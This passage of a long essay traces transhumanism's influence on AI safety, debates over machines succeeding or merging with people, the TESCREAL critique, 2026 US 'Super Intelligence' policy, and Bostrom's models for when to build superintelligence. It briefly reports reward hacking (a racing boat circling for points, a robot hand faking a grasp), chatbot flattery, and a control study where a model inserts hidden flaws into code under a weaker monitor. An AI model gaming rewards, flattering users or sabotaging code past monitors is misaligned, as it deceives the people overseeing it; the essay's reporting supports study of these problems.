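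The transhumanist circle influenced who founded some of the leading AI laboratories and what those founders said they were afraid of. But the methods that made today's systems possible came mainly from university and industrial researchers who had no connection with the Singularity Institute, and companies would have pursued those methods for profit in any case. Altman was therefore exaggerating when he wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had probably done more than anyone to speed up general AI, by interesting people in it, helping DeepMind get funding and influencing the decision to start OpenAI. Altman had been trading jokes with a critic of his company. Yudkowsky had once wanted to speed up general AI, but had abandoned that aim.

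### What AI safety took from elsewhere

Few machine learning researchers knew how to act on a warning about sand counters. In 2016 Amodei, Christopher Olah and colleagues published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which used an office cleaning robot as its example instead. The robot might knock over a vase because nobody had told it that vases matter, or cover up a mess so that it could no longer see any dirt. The paper listed five problems that researchers could study with existing systems, and said that people could discuss accidents productively without invoking extreme scenarios.

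Real examples followed. Later that year, OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing game by rewarding it for points. The boat circled a lagoon, hitting the same targets and repeatedly catching fire. It never finished the race, but it scored about 20 per cent more than human players. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Legg and Amodei, trained simulated robots by asking people which of two video clips looked better. One robot that was supposed to grasp an object learned to put its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only seemed to be holding the object.

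These failures let researchers test whether a remedy worked, which the philosophical arguments had not. They also supported part of Yudkowsky's case against Hibbard. Companies now train chatbots partly on human approval, which loosely resembles Hibbard's plan, and the chatbots tend to flatter their users. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT within days because it agreed with people too readily. Flattery is far less serious than a galaxy of smiling faces, however, and OpenAI noticed and corrected the problem. A catastrophe would require a system that could prevent such a correction, and the behavior of a boat in a video game is not evidence that a system could do this.

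Security specialists contributed different habits. They assume that someone will attack a system, hire people to try, and give each program only the access it needs. In 2023 Redwood Research applied this approach to AI itself, assuming that a capable model might be trying to slip hidden flaws into the code it wrote. The researchers used a weaker, trusted model to flag suspicious work and had people check a limited amount of it, while another team played the attacker. This is close to the confinement that Drexler proposed and Vinge rejected, except that researchers can now measure how often the attacker wins.

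### What still depends on transhumanism

A researcher can work on flattery or hidden flaws without believing anything More or Bostrom wrote about the human condition, but other parts of the field require stronger assumptions.

| Premise | What depends on it |
|---|---|
| People may rightly use technology to change the human condition | None of the technical work |
| Machines could far surpass people | Research on AI takeover, and on supervising systems more capable than their supervisors |
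| Machine intelligence could rise very fast | The claim that people may get only one chance to get alignment right |
| Possible future people count as much as people alive now | The claim that AI risk outranks almost every other problem |

Only the first premise is distinctively transhumanist. Alan Turing said in 1951 that we should expect machines to take control at some stage. In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that people who start a machine they can't interrupt had better be sure its purpose is the one they really want. Neither man's concern depended on nanotechnology or space colonies, and a person who hated the idea of posthumans would have at least as much reason to worry.

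Turing's and Wiener's warnings prompted little organised research in the following forty years, when no machine came close to justifying it. Transhumanists worked on the problem early because they already expected superintelligence within their lifetimes. The last premise in the table also helped the field attract funding, because several large donors chose AI safety partly for the sake of future generations. Critics who call the field a transhumanist ideology are therefore more accurate about its origins than about most of its present research.

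### The word moves into government

"Superintelligence" has since become an official term in the United States, with almost none of its old meaning. President Donald Trump argued in a speech to the United Nations General Assembly on 22 September 2026 that the word "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake" (MeriTalk, *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace 'AI' With 'Super Intelligence'*, 2026). A week later he signed the executive order *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026).

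Donald Trump's order, reprinted in full in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'*, directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" in letters, websites, reports and policy documents. Agencies need not change existing regulations or contracts. *What's In A Name?* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Arnold & Porter, adds that the order changes no statute and puts no obligations on private companies. On 8 October, Trump posted that the White House regards people who still say "Artificial Intelligence" as "THE ENEMY", though he named no penalty.

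John Croxton of Defense One pointed out before the signing that the new name was already a technical term. In *'Super Intelligence'*, Croxton (2026) calls the change an attempt to rebrand AI. The order gives the term the existing legal definition of artificial intelligence, which covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by people. A program that suggests films fits that definition but is far from superintelligent in Bostrom's sense.

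The president's science adviser has until late November 2026 to propose a new legal definition, which only Congress can adopt. The order says the new definition should reflect what today's leading systems can do. It describes this as amplifying human ingenuity and doesn't mention surpassing people.

Policymakers now use the same name. On the day of the order, six technology companies signed a voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They promised audits, outside evaluations and internal controls, including measures to stop models from hacking (Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord*, 2026). On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent will also be members (Carter, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay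 Clayton*, 2026). The group has 120 days to report on the technology's risks and opportunities.

Yudkowsky and Bostrom wrote about some of those risks, but federal policy no longer has a separate term for the superintelligent machines they feared. The order's definition covers both those machines and spam filters.

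## Do transhumanists want machines to replace people?

A few transhumanists want machines to replace people, and some of them say so openly. Most instead promise people longer and better lives, with the option of becoming more than human. Critics often treat the two aims as one, partly because both depend on the same technologies. The confusion mattered more in 2026, when a US senator told voters that the heads of AI companies were planning to replace humanity.

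### Four positions

Hans Moravec took the most radical view. In *Mind Children* (1988) he described intelligent machines as humanity's offspring, which would go off to seek their fortunes while "we, their aged parents, silently fade away". He didn't want the machines to kill anyone, and in a later book he imagined people living in comfortable retirement on Earth, though he thought they should "bow out when we can no longer contribute". Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on training machines by trial and error, said in 2023 that "we should not resist succession, but embrace and prepare for it". The businessman Daniel Faggella wants people to build a "worthy successor", a mind so capable and morally valuable that they would gladly let it decide the future of life.

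Ray Kurzweil expects people to merge with their machines rather than be replaced by them. In *The Singularity Is Near*, he wrote that the resulting world would be "still human" but would transcend our biological roots. Sam Altman called a merge "probably our best-case scenario" in his 2017 blog post *The Merge*. He used the term broadly, with examples ranging from electrodes in the brain to becoming "really close friends with a chatbot".

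Other transhumanists leave the matter to individual choice. In his 1998 introduction, Bostrom wanted technology to let "those who so want" become posthuman. In his 2006 essay *Why I Want to Be a Posthuman When I Grow Up*, quoted in The American Scholar's *The End Is Only the Beginning*, he invites readers to imagine their 170th birthday, when they feel stronger than ever and listen to music that far surpasses Mozart. Anders Sandberg has defended morphological freedom, his term for the right to alter one's own body or leave it alone. The Conversation notes that some transhumanists want to upload their minds and settle the cosmos, while others would stay organic and improve their bodies through genetic engineering.

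The last position is that machines should serve people, who remain in charge. In his 2001 postscript, Bostrom wrote that the aim should be "not technology instead of humanity, but technology for humanity". He gave love as an example. A machine might make someone feel loved, but that person may want the love of a particular human being, which no machine can supply. Bostrom also believed in free choice about enhancement. The two views are compatible, because people can change themselves with machines while keeping control of the machines. Neither is compatible with Moravec's view, in which people eventually give up control.

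### Would machine heirs keep what people value?

Sutton argued on a podcast in 2025 that succession is inevitable, either to AI or to people enhanced by AI. Nobody governs the whole of humanity, he said, so nobody can stop AI research everywhere. He predicted that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence functions and won't stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent beings will gain the most resources and power over time.

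All of this could be true without making succession desirable. Someone certain that people will one day lose control could still care a great deal about when they lose it and to what. Sutton's conclusion also leaves room for enhanced people, so it doesn't have to mean machines replace everybody.

Robin Hanson offers a better reason to welcome machine heirs. He argues that people who fear such machines usually compare them with today's humans, but should compare them with our biological descendants, who would also change. Someone from the year 1000 would find many modern values shocking, and we might well feel the same about the values of people in 3000. Anyone who accepts those people as heirs needs a reason to reject machines that grew out of the same culture. Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, seems to have thought there was no good reason to reject them. According to Elon Musk, Page called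 him a "speciesist" for siding with humans against digital life.

Yudkowsky had already suggested a reason in his 2009 essay *Value Is Fragile*. People value many different things, and a mind that lacked just one of these values might produce a worthless future. If it had every human value except a dislike of boredom, for example, it might find the single best experience and repeat it for ever. Our biological descendants would probably inherit boredom, curiosity and affection unless they chose to remove them, however much their opinions changed. A machine would have these traits only if its training produced them. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom used the phrase "a Disneyland without children" for a bleaker possibility, a civilisation with miraculous technology in which nobody is conscious.

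Faggella accepts part of this, since he requires a worthy successor to be conscious. But nobody has a reliable test for consciousness in machines. A system that learned from human writing could describe a rich inner life whether or not it had one. Without such a test, people would be handing the future to machines irreversibly, with no way to check beforehand whether the machines were conscious.

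Suppose someone did find such a test, and the machines passed it. A person who judges the future only by how much good it contains, no matter who enjoys it, might prefer a world of wiser and happier machines to ours. But the people alive at the time could still object if the machines replaced them. Moravec likens them to aged parents, but parents generally choose to retire, and nobody consulted the billions of people in his comparison.

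The philosopher Bernard Williams went further in *The Human Prejudice*. He imagined well-meaning aliens who could run the Earth better than we do, and thought the natural question for any human who supported them was "Whose side are you on?" Page would presumably call this speciesism too. The objection about consent is harder to dismiss, because it doesn't assume that humans matter more than other minds. A defender of succession could answer it by waiting until people agreed to step aside, or by letting machines settle other planets and leave the Earth alone.

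### Can people merge with machines and stay in control?

Altman argued that two species will come into conflict if both want to dominate the planet. He would rather have "one team where all members care about the well-being of everyone else". Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap* makes a related case for an "accelerated fusion of man and machine", arguing that people may otherwise lose their grasp on the world.

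One difficulty is that people are slow. In 2024 the neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimated that human behaviour, from typing to solving a Rubik's cube, conveys only about ten bits of information a second. A brain implant could replace the keyboard, but the person using it would think no faster. If a company could work faster by removing the human from the partnership, its competitors would feel pressure to do the same. People would then face the independent machines that Altman hoped to avoid fighting. His plan therefore depends on stopping anyone from building them. He called for worldwide coordination, but in the same post he wrote that the process "probably cannot be stopped".

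Kurzweil's version avoids the slowness by having the machine do nearly all the thinking. If people extend their minds "many millions-fold" by 2045, as he predicts, the original brain will supply less than a millionth of the total. An outside observer could not easily tell whether the person had grown, as Kurzweil would say, or a machine had absorbed the person, as a critic might say.

The freedom to refuse enhancement is also harder to protect than it sounds. The philosopher Émile Torres (2026), in *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun*, quotes Kurzweil's warning that those who decline to upgrade "won't be around for very long to influence the debate". Even without coercion, if enhanced people did every job better, the rest might lose their incomes and then their political influence. A right to refuse enhancement would protect them much better if it came with a guaranteed share of the wealth.

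### Would an upload be the same person?

*Mind Children* contains a famous description of uploading. A robot surgeon opens the skull of a patient who stays awake. It scans a thin layer of the brain, writes a program that behaves the same way, and lets the patient switch back and forth between the tissue and the program. When the patient can't tell the difference, the surgeon removes the layer and starts on the next. Eventually the skull is empty and the patient's mind is running on a computer. Moravec thought the patient would survive because he saw a person as a pattern and a process, and believed the material carrying the pattern didn't matter. If the process continues, he wrote, "I am preserved."

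Copying is a problem for this view. Suppose a scanner could record your brain without harming it, and a computer then ran a simulation of it. Two individuals would now remember your childhood, one in the scanner and one in the computer. They could not both be you, because they would be distinct and might lead separate lives. Most people would say you were the one in the scanner. But if the upload isn't you while your body is alive, it is hard to see how destroying your body could make it you. On this reasoning, a scan that destroyed your brain would kill you and leave a replacement.

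David Chalmers set out this argument in his 2010 paper on the singularity, along with one for the opposite conclusion. In the second, doctors replace 1 per cent of a man's brain each month with circuits that do the same job, and finish after 100 months. He presumably survives the first operation, and no later one seems more dangerous. If he survives every step, he survives the whole process. For this reason, Chalmers thought gradual uploading was the safest kind.

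The two arguments are hard to combine. If the doctors did the operations a second apart, the gradual method would be almost the same as a scan that destroyed the brain. Either the patient's survival depends on how fast the doctors work, which seems strange, or one of the arguments is wrong.

Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that what matters in survival is whether someone in the future will have the right connections to a person's present memories, character and intentions. An upload could have those connections even if it wasn't strictly the same person, so in his view it could offer nearly everything worth having in survival. This view makes copying far less alarming, but to accept it people have to give up the conviction that there must be a definite answer to whether they will wake up in the computer, and most find that very hard.

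In 2020 David Bourget and Chalmers asked academic philosophers whether someone whose brain was replaced by a digital emulation would survive. About 54 per cent accepted or leaned towards the view that the person would die, and about 28 per cent that the person would survive. The survey can't settle the question, but it should worry anyone who offers uploading as humanity's escape from superintelligence. Even the philosophers who thought the person would survive were assuming that the upload would be conscious, since without consciousness nobody would have survived in any sense that mattered.

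This disagreement affects what it would mean for merging with machines to end humanity. In Truthdig's *Sam Altman’s Dangerous Singularity Delusions*, Torres argues that if everyone became digital, *Homo sapiens* would be extinct, so Altman's plan for avoiding extinction would bring it about. Torres is right about the biology, but if Moravec was right that a person is a pattern, the species could disappear without anybody dying. If most philosophers are right, everyone who uploaded would be dead, and humanity would be extinct in the ordinary sense.

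### The TESCREAL criticism

Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru have made the most influential case against transhumanism's role in AI. In a 2024 paper in the journal *First Monday*, they group seven movements under the acronym TESCREAL: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Cosmism resembles extropianism, with more emphasis on settling space. Rationalism here means the LessWrong community. Longtermism is the view that our effects on the distant future are among the most important considerations in ethics.

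DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from the research institute that Gebru founded, summarises the argument that much of the drive to build human-level AI comes from a moral framework "rooted in the Anglo-American eugenics tradition of the twentieth century". Gebru and Torres say that, as a result, racism, sexism and prejudice against disabled people remain widespread in the movement. They also argue that the movement's systems harm marginalised groups and concentrate power, while talk of "safety" helps the builders avoid accountability. Jaiswal's *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2025) explains that Gebru and Torres distinguish two waves of eugenics. The first tried to control who had children, and the second hopes to improve people through genetic technology.

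Part of the history is well documented, including Julian Huxley's role in the Eugenics Society. In 1996 Bostrom, one of transhumanism's main thinkers, sent a message to the extropians' mailing list, where much of the movement took shape. In it he used a racial slur and claimed that black people were less intelligent than white people. He apologised in 2023, after learning that someone was about to publish the message.

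This history doesn't show that eugenics drives AI companies today. Profit is an obvious motive for them, and biased training data can produce a biased system whatever its makers believe. An idea's origin also doesn't settle whether it is true. If machines can start an intelligence explosion, they can do so regardless of who first described one. The history is still a good reason to check particular assumptions, such as the assumption that all minds can be ranked on a single scale of intelligence.

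A common reply is that the seven movements disagree too much to count as one ideology. Brennan's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* compares Yudkowsky with the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, both of whom Torres and Gebru include. Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research indefinitely because he expects it to kill everyone. Andreessen thinks AI will be the most beneficial invention in history, and blames those who want to delay it for deaths it could have prevented. Many effective altruists worry about AI without accepting transhumanism at all.

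Brennan concedes that the label identifies a real similarity. Yudkowsky and Andreessen both assume that human minds aren't unique, that the future will soon become very strange, and that humanity's intelligent descendants should spread across the stars. Brennan compares this with American politics, where the two main parties fight bitterly but both believe in elections. Torres has called the two camps' visions of the future "more or less identical", which may be fair for the distant future but is misleading for present policy. By Brennan's account, Torres, like Yudkowsky, supports a moratorium on AI research, and so is closer to Yudkowsky on this issue than Andreessen is.

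Globaia's digest of the paper adds that many people who work on AI don't know how close they are to these ideologies, and that not everyone associated with the ideologies holds all of their views. This partly answers Brennan's complaint that Torres treats the group as a single bloc. But it also makes the theory harder to test, because an engineer who has never heard of extropianism can still count as evidence of its influence.

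Many AI safety researchers work to prevent machines from replacing people, so they fit poorly in a group that supposedly wants this to happen. In Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024), Yoshua Bengio responds to the views of Page and Sutton by saying, "I personally think this should be criminalized." He was referring to building AI systems that could overpower people and that have self-interest by design.

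Yudkowsky opposes replacing humanity, but not absolutely. Torres quotes him as willing to sacrifice "all of humanity" if that were the only reliable way to bring good superintelligent beings into existence. He was answering a hypothetical question, however. He expects the AI that companies are now building to destroy everything he values, which is why he wants them to stop.

### What the executives said and what critics heard

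Transhumanism became a target for both the American right and left in 2026. On the right, the Princeton political theorist Conti wrote in *The End of Vocation* (2026) that an "ideology of technological succession, or transhumanism" was guiding AI entrepreneurs. He began with a speech in which Secretary of State Marco Rubio attacked communism for imagining a world without heroes or great causes. Conti thought the description fitted the AI industry's plans even better, and predicted "more science but fewer, or no, scientists".

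Conti wrongly treats transhumanism and succession as the same thing, but his main objection doesn't depend on that. Even perfectly obedient machines could take over the work through which people now distinguish themselves, so the objection also applies to Bostrom's "technology for humanity". People still play chess and admire its champions decades after computers began beating them, which is some comfort. Science may be different, because a chess player wants to beat another person, while a scientist usually wants to be the one who finds something out, and can't do that if a machine already has.

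On the left, Senator Bernie Sanders had long warned about losing control of AI by accident. His *AI poses unprecedented threats. Congress must act now* described a "very real fear" that superintelligent AI could replace humans in controlling the planet. In an October 2026 column for *The Atlantic*, he went further and argued that some of the industry's richest men would accept or welcome that outcome. *Злиття з машинами вже триває* (2026), from the Ukrainian outlet Інше ТВ, reports that he traced their views to transhumanism, which he called a once marginal ideology that now shapes the basic beliefs of very powerful people.

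The table compares several of the statements that Sanders and Torres rely on with the conclusions they draw.

| Speaker | Statement | Critic's conclusion | Support for the conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman, 2017 | Merging is "probably our best-case scenario" | Torres: he is a "pro-extinctionist" | Only if merging counts as extinction |
| Musk, October 2026 | Spreading superintelligence to the stars would be a great success for a biological bootloader | Sanders: humanity is just a step towards digital superintelligence | Considerable, though it is one short post |
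| Peter Thiel, 2025 | Hesitated when asked whether humanity should survive, then said yes | Sanders: an example of the same outlook | Weak |
| Dario Amodei | AI models might be conscious | Sanders: another example | Very weak |

In 2014, Musk wrote that he hoped people were not just the bootloader for digital superintelligence. A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer's operating system and then hands over to it. He now seems happier with the idea, yet he also says that his brain-implant company, Neuralink, is meant to bring about a "symbiosis" with AI, which would need a living human partner.

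Altman also mentioned the bootloader, as the alternative to a successful merge. People might start digital intelligence and "then fade into an evolutionary tree branch". Later accounts present his view more harshly. According to Nakanune.ru's *Сенатор США заявил об идеологии трансгуманизма у руководства ИИ-гигантов*, a Russian summary of the Sanders column, Altman predicts either the death of humanity or its complete integration with computers. Torres writes that by Altman's own account people will be "enslaved and then eliminated", and that this is Altman's best case. But Altman told *The New Yorker* in 2016 that any future without a merge would bring conflict, in which "we enslave the AI or it enslaves us", and this was the outcome he wanted to avoid.

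Torres's point about Altman's own wishes is stronger. In the same interview, Altman said he would love to have his brain uploaded, and he later joined the waiting list of Nectome, a company that hopes to preserve brains for that purpose. On 1 May 2026 he wrote that OpenAI wanted to build tools to "augment and elevate people, not entities to replace them". That statement is compatible with his wish to be uploaded if an uploaded person is still a person, but most people who read it would not guess that he has this wish. Torres also asks who would own the computers on which uploaded people lived, a question Altman's post does not address.

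Amodei's remark doesn't belong with the others, because someone can think AI might be conscious, and might therefore deserve some protection, without wanting it to take over. Shorouk News' *السيناتور الأمريكي بيرني ساندرز*, which covers a video version of Sanders's argument, reports that he also criticised the Anthropic co-founder Christopher Olah for asking people to imagine AI flourishing alongside humanity, but "alongside" suggests coexistence.

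Sanders had religious support. In May 2026 Pope Leo XIV published an encyclical, a formal letter on Catholic teaching, in which he warned against reducing people to data or to parts of a machine. According to Інше ТВ, he wrote that humanity must never be replaced or surpassed. The objection to surpassing humanity goes much further than the objection to replacing it, because it would rule out superintelligent machines even if they obeyed people completely.

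The senator's own proposal is less clear. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) described it in September as a permanent ban on superintelligence, while Інше ТВ says the ban would last until a federal body could guarantee that the technology was safe. A safety guarantee would address the fear of losing control by accident, but it would not stop people from choosing to hand over control or merge with machines, which is the column's main subject.

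The historian Jill Lepore focuses on political power. In an interview with Hedges (2026), *The Rise and Fall of the Artificial State (w/ Jill Lepore)*, she argues that some technology leaders want automated systems to replace liberal democracy. She traces their outlook to science fiction and to the technocracy movement of the early twentieth century, which wanted engineers to run society. Her account differs from the ancestry Gebru and Torres propose, and it doesn't depend on any view about posthumans, because a government could hand its decisions to machines while its citizens remained human.

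### What do AI researchers and the public want?

A few famous executives can't show what most people in AI believe, and surveys of the field mostly don't cover whether researchers want machines to replace people. In late 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. The median respondent gave a 5 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, or 10 per cent when the question was worded differently. A researcher who forecast a high chance might dread that outcome or welcome it.

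The poll figures that Sanders cites have a similar limit, since they don't measure what people think of enhancement. In those polls, 91 per cent of Americans thought AI needs safeguards, 74 per cent distrusted the heads of AI companies and 73 per cent feared that the technology could threaten human survival. The Pew Research Center asked about enhancement more directly in a 2021 survey on brain chips that would help people process information faster. Only 13 per cent of Americans thought widespread use would be good for society, and 56 per cent thought it would be bad.

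The closest thing to a count of people in AI who favour replacement comes from the researcher Andrew Critch. He said in 2023 that, of the AI professionals he had talked to about human extinction, more than 5 per cent thought it would be morally acceptable for AI to cause it, and about another 5 per cent thought it would be good. He was relying on memory, and people who seek out such conversations may hold unusual views, so his figures are weak evidence of how common the opinion is across the field.

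## Which technology should come first, and how soon should superintelligence be built?

People who want superintelligent machines have to decide what should come before them and how long to wait. Transhumanists first argued about the order, because they expected superintelligence and nanotechnology to arrive within decades of each other and thought that either could kill everyone. The argument has since moved to timing. Both answers depend heavily on how much safer AI becomes while people wait, and nobody knows how to measure that.

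### Superintelligence or nanotechnology first?

In his 2002 paper *Existential Risks*, Bostrom proposed differential technological development, a policy of slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up those that protect people, especially from other technologies. He thought a ban on anything with large commercial value would probably fail, but that people could influence how fast technologies arrived and in what order. For example, he wanted vaccines to advance faster than biological weapons, and defences against hostile replicators to exist before many groups could make the replicators.

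*Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003) applies this policy to superintelligence. Bostrom argued that a superintelligence could help protect people from the misuse of nanotechnology, while nanotechnology would do nothing to make superintelligence safer. People would have to survive both dangers in turn if nanotechnology came first, but might face only one if superintelligence came first and went well. He concluded that building superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible" would minimise the total risk.

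An example with invented numbers shows how the argument works and where it can fail. Suppose nanotechnology has a 20 per cent chance of killing everyone and superintelligence has a 30 per cent chance.

| Order | Danger from nanotechnology | Danger from AI | Chance of surviving both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nanotechnology first, AI no safer for the delay | 20% | 30% | 56% |
| AI first, which then removes the danger from nanotechnology | 0% | 30% | 70% |
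| Nanotechnology first, AI safer for the delay | 20% | 10% | 72% |

With these numbers, developing nanotechnology first is better only if the delay cuts the danger from AI below 12.5 per cent. The result also depends on how well the superintelligence protects against nanotechnology. If it only halved that danger, the chance of survival with AI first would fall from 70 to 63 per cent.

The delay might also make AI more dangerous. Drexler's molecular computers would have made computing power extremely cheap, and Bostrom worried in *Superintelligence* (2014) that faster hardware would let people build powerful AI with less understanding of how it worked. If the danger from AI rose to 40 per cent, the chance of survival with nanotechnology first would be only 48 per cent. Bostrom still preferred superintelligence to come before nanotechnology, but he also wanted more time to work out how to control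 it, and he could have both only if nanotechnology was slow to arrive.

Nobody has built a molecular assembler, and AI is far ahead, so for now nobody has to choose between them. The argument for building superintelligence first, so that it can protect against other dangerous technologies, applies more urgently to engineered diseases. But AI systems well short of superintelligence could help people design such diseases, so developing superintelligence might create some of the danger it is supposed to remove.

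### Why accept a 97 per cent risk?

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) considers only the interests of people alive now and leaves out possibilities he calls "arcane", such as aliens or the idea that we live in a simulation. He rejects other writers' comparison of building superintelligence to Russian roulette, because a person who refuses to play roulette is safe, whereas about 170,000 people die every day without superintelligence. He thinks humanity is more like a patient with a fatal heart condition who is considering a dangerous operation.

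His simplest model offers two options, to launch superintelligence immediately or never to launch it. Without it, he gives the average person another 40 years, roughly the difference between global life expectancy at birth and the median age. With it, he assumes that medicine would give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 per cent a year. At that rate people would live for another 1,400 years on average. If the launch has a probability *x* of killing everyone, it increases average remaining life whenever

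(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any risk below about 97 per cent.

The general version allows for changes in the quality of life. If the yearly death rate is *m*₀ before the launch and *m*₁ after a successful one, and a year of life has quality *q*₀ before and *q*₁ after, the launch is worthwhile when the risk is below

1 − (*q*₀ × *m*₁)/(*q*₁ × *m*₀).

Nearly all of the 97 per cent comes from the assumption that superintelligence would cure ageing. If it gave people only 20 more years, for a total of 60, the highest acceptable risk would be 33 per cent. If those 60 years were also twice as good as life is now, the highest acceptable risk would be 67 per cent.

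The model also assumes that everyone would get the treatment. If only one person in ten did, and the rest lived as long as they do now, the average after a successful launch would be 176 years and the threshold 77 per cent. Nine people in ten would then face the danger and gain no extra years.

Bostrom points out that a hostile superintelligence might leave some people alive, which would make a higher chance of misalignment tolerable. But his model gives no weight to the possibility that survivors might live in conditions worse than death. If half of all failed launches left people suffering for 1,400 years, and each of those years was as bad as a year of ordinary life is good, the highest tolerable chance of misalignment would fall to about 65 per cent.

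A critic in an online discussion of the paper tested the 97 per cent figure by imagining a treatment that would certainly kill 97 per cent of people and give the rest 1,400 more years each. Average remaining life would rise from 40 years to 42, so by the model's measure the treatment would be worthwhile, but almost everyone would find it monstrous. The critic added that anyone who cared even slightly about future generations should prefer this treatment to a 97 per cent chance of extinction, because the survivors could have descendants.

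Bostrom replied that the simple model shows only when a launch raises life expectancy, and that it would be highly misleading to call a 97 per cent risk "acceptable" on that basis. He also thought there might be a moral difference between killing people and allowing technology to advance. That distinction is weaker for a company that knowingly launches a machine it expects to kill everyone. But his main reply is fair, so it would be wrong to quote the 97 per cent as his recommendation.

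### How long should people wait?

A more realistic model lets people delay the launch while researchers make AI safer. Suppose the danger starts at *P*₀ and shrinks at a steady rate *k*, so that after *t* years it is *P*₀ × exp(−*kt*). The average remaining life of people alive today is then

*E*(*t*) = [1 − exp(−*m*₀*t*)]/*m*₀ + exp(−*m*₀*t*) × [1 − *P*₀ × exp(−*kt*)]/*m*₁.

The first part counts the years that people live before the launch. The second part multiplies the chance that a person is still alive at the launch by the chance that it goes well and by the 1,400 years (1/*m*₁) that would follow. The best date is the one at which a little more waiting would neither raise nor lower the total, so the slope of *E*(*t*) is zero. Solving for *t* gives

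*t* = (1/*k*) × ln[*P*₀(*k* + *m*₀)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)].

If the logarithm is zero or negative, the best time is now. Otherwise people should wait until the danger has fallen to (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *k*).

If the starting danger is 50 per cent, with *k* = 0.1, *m*₀ = 1/40 and *m*₁ = 1/1,400, the best delay is about 9.5 years. Bostrom gives the same formula in an appendix but measures safety progress as the percentage by which the danger falls each year. A fall of 10 per cent a year makes *k* about 0.105 and the best delay 9.4 years. The table shows the results of his formula for this case.

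| Launch after | Danger at launch | People alive today who have already died | Average remaining life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 years | 50% | 0% | 700 years |
| 5 years | 30% | 12% | 875 years |
| 9.4 years | 19% | 21% | 910 years |
| 20 years | 6% | 39% | 813 years |
| 50 years | 0.3% | 71% | 429 years |

Even on the model's best date, the launch has a 19 per cent chance of killing everyone. That date is still best in the model because waiting until the danger was negligible would deprive most people alive today of their chance of a much longer life. But expected remaining life changes fairly little near the best date. Waiting 20 years instead of 9.4 would cut the danger by two-thirds and reduce the average person's expected remaining life by about 11 per cent. Someone who cared mostly about people alive today, but also a little about those who might come later, could easily prefer the longer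 wait.

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* also gives the best delay for other starting points.

| Yearly fall in the danger | Starting danger of 20% | Starting danger of 50% | Starting danger of 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
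| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

An early launch is favoured if research barely reduces the danger, since people die while waiting and get little in return, or if it reduces the danger very quickly, since the work is soon done. Long delays are best when the danger is high and falls slowly but steadily. The published table seems to have a mistake in its entry for a starting danger of 95 per cent that falls by 1 per cent a year. It gives a delay of 14.3 years, the same as for 80 per cent, but the formula gives about 31.

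The weak point is *k*, because nobody knows whether a year of safety research reduces the danger by 1 per cent or by 50 per cent. The danger might even rise during a delay if developers made their systems more powerful and safety research did not keep up.

### What would change the date?

Most people care less about a benefit the further away it is. Economists represent this with a discount rate. At 3 per cent a year, another 1,400 years of life is worth about 33 years now, while the ordinary 40 years is worth 18. The longer life is then less than twice as valuable as the ordinary one, instead of 35 times. If the choice is between launching superintelligence now and never launching it, the highest acceptable risk falls from 97 to 44 per cent.

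The best delay rises from 9.4 to 11.3 years in the central example, but from zero to 29 years if the danger falls by only 1 per cent a year.

Bostrom finds that discounting can also favour an earlier launch. If life after the launch would be much better as well as longer, impatient people want it to begin sooner. With the same 3 per cent rate and life twice as good, the best delay in the central example is 6.7 years.

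People also dislike gambling with their lives. Few would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining years or killed them immediately. To allow for this, Bostrom uses estimates from health economics to make each extra year worth a little less than the one before. This lengthens the 6.7 years to 8.4. However, the estimates come from choices about ordinary lifespans, and nobody has had to choose between 40 years and 1,400 years.

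The best launch date varies greatly between people. On the same formula, without discounting, someone with 10 years left to live should want to wait only about four months, while someone with 60 years left should want to wait almost 13 years. Bostrom argues that a policy giving extra weight to the worst off would favour an earlier launch, because the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose and less time to wait.

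One objection is that people have had a full life by about 70 and gain little from more years, so the young should count for more. Bostrom replies that old age now usually brings illness and loneliness, which the new medicine is supposed to remove. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. Outsiders who judge that the very old have had enough life may be wrong.

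Better medicine developed without superintelligence would be a reason to build superintelligence later. If doctors could slow ageing enough to give people another 400 years, the best wait in the central example would be about 32 years, and the danger at launch would be below 2 per cent. Transhumanists have always wanted longer lives, so they might sensibly try to cure ageing first and build superintelligence later. Bostrom agrees that such a breakthrough could justify a much longer delay. Critics complained that he never estimated how likely one was, although the case for hurrying depends on nobody finding another cure.

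They also asked why the paper left out cryonics. A later superintelligence may be able to revive people who die during a delay, if freezing preserves them well enough. Bostrom answered that current methods might already be good enough, but almost nobody uses them and the social obstacles look formidable. Cryonics could therefore weaken the case for building superintelligence quickly only if far more people chose it.

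### What if future people count?

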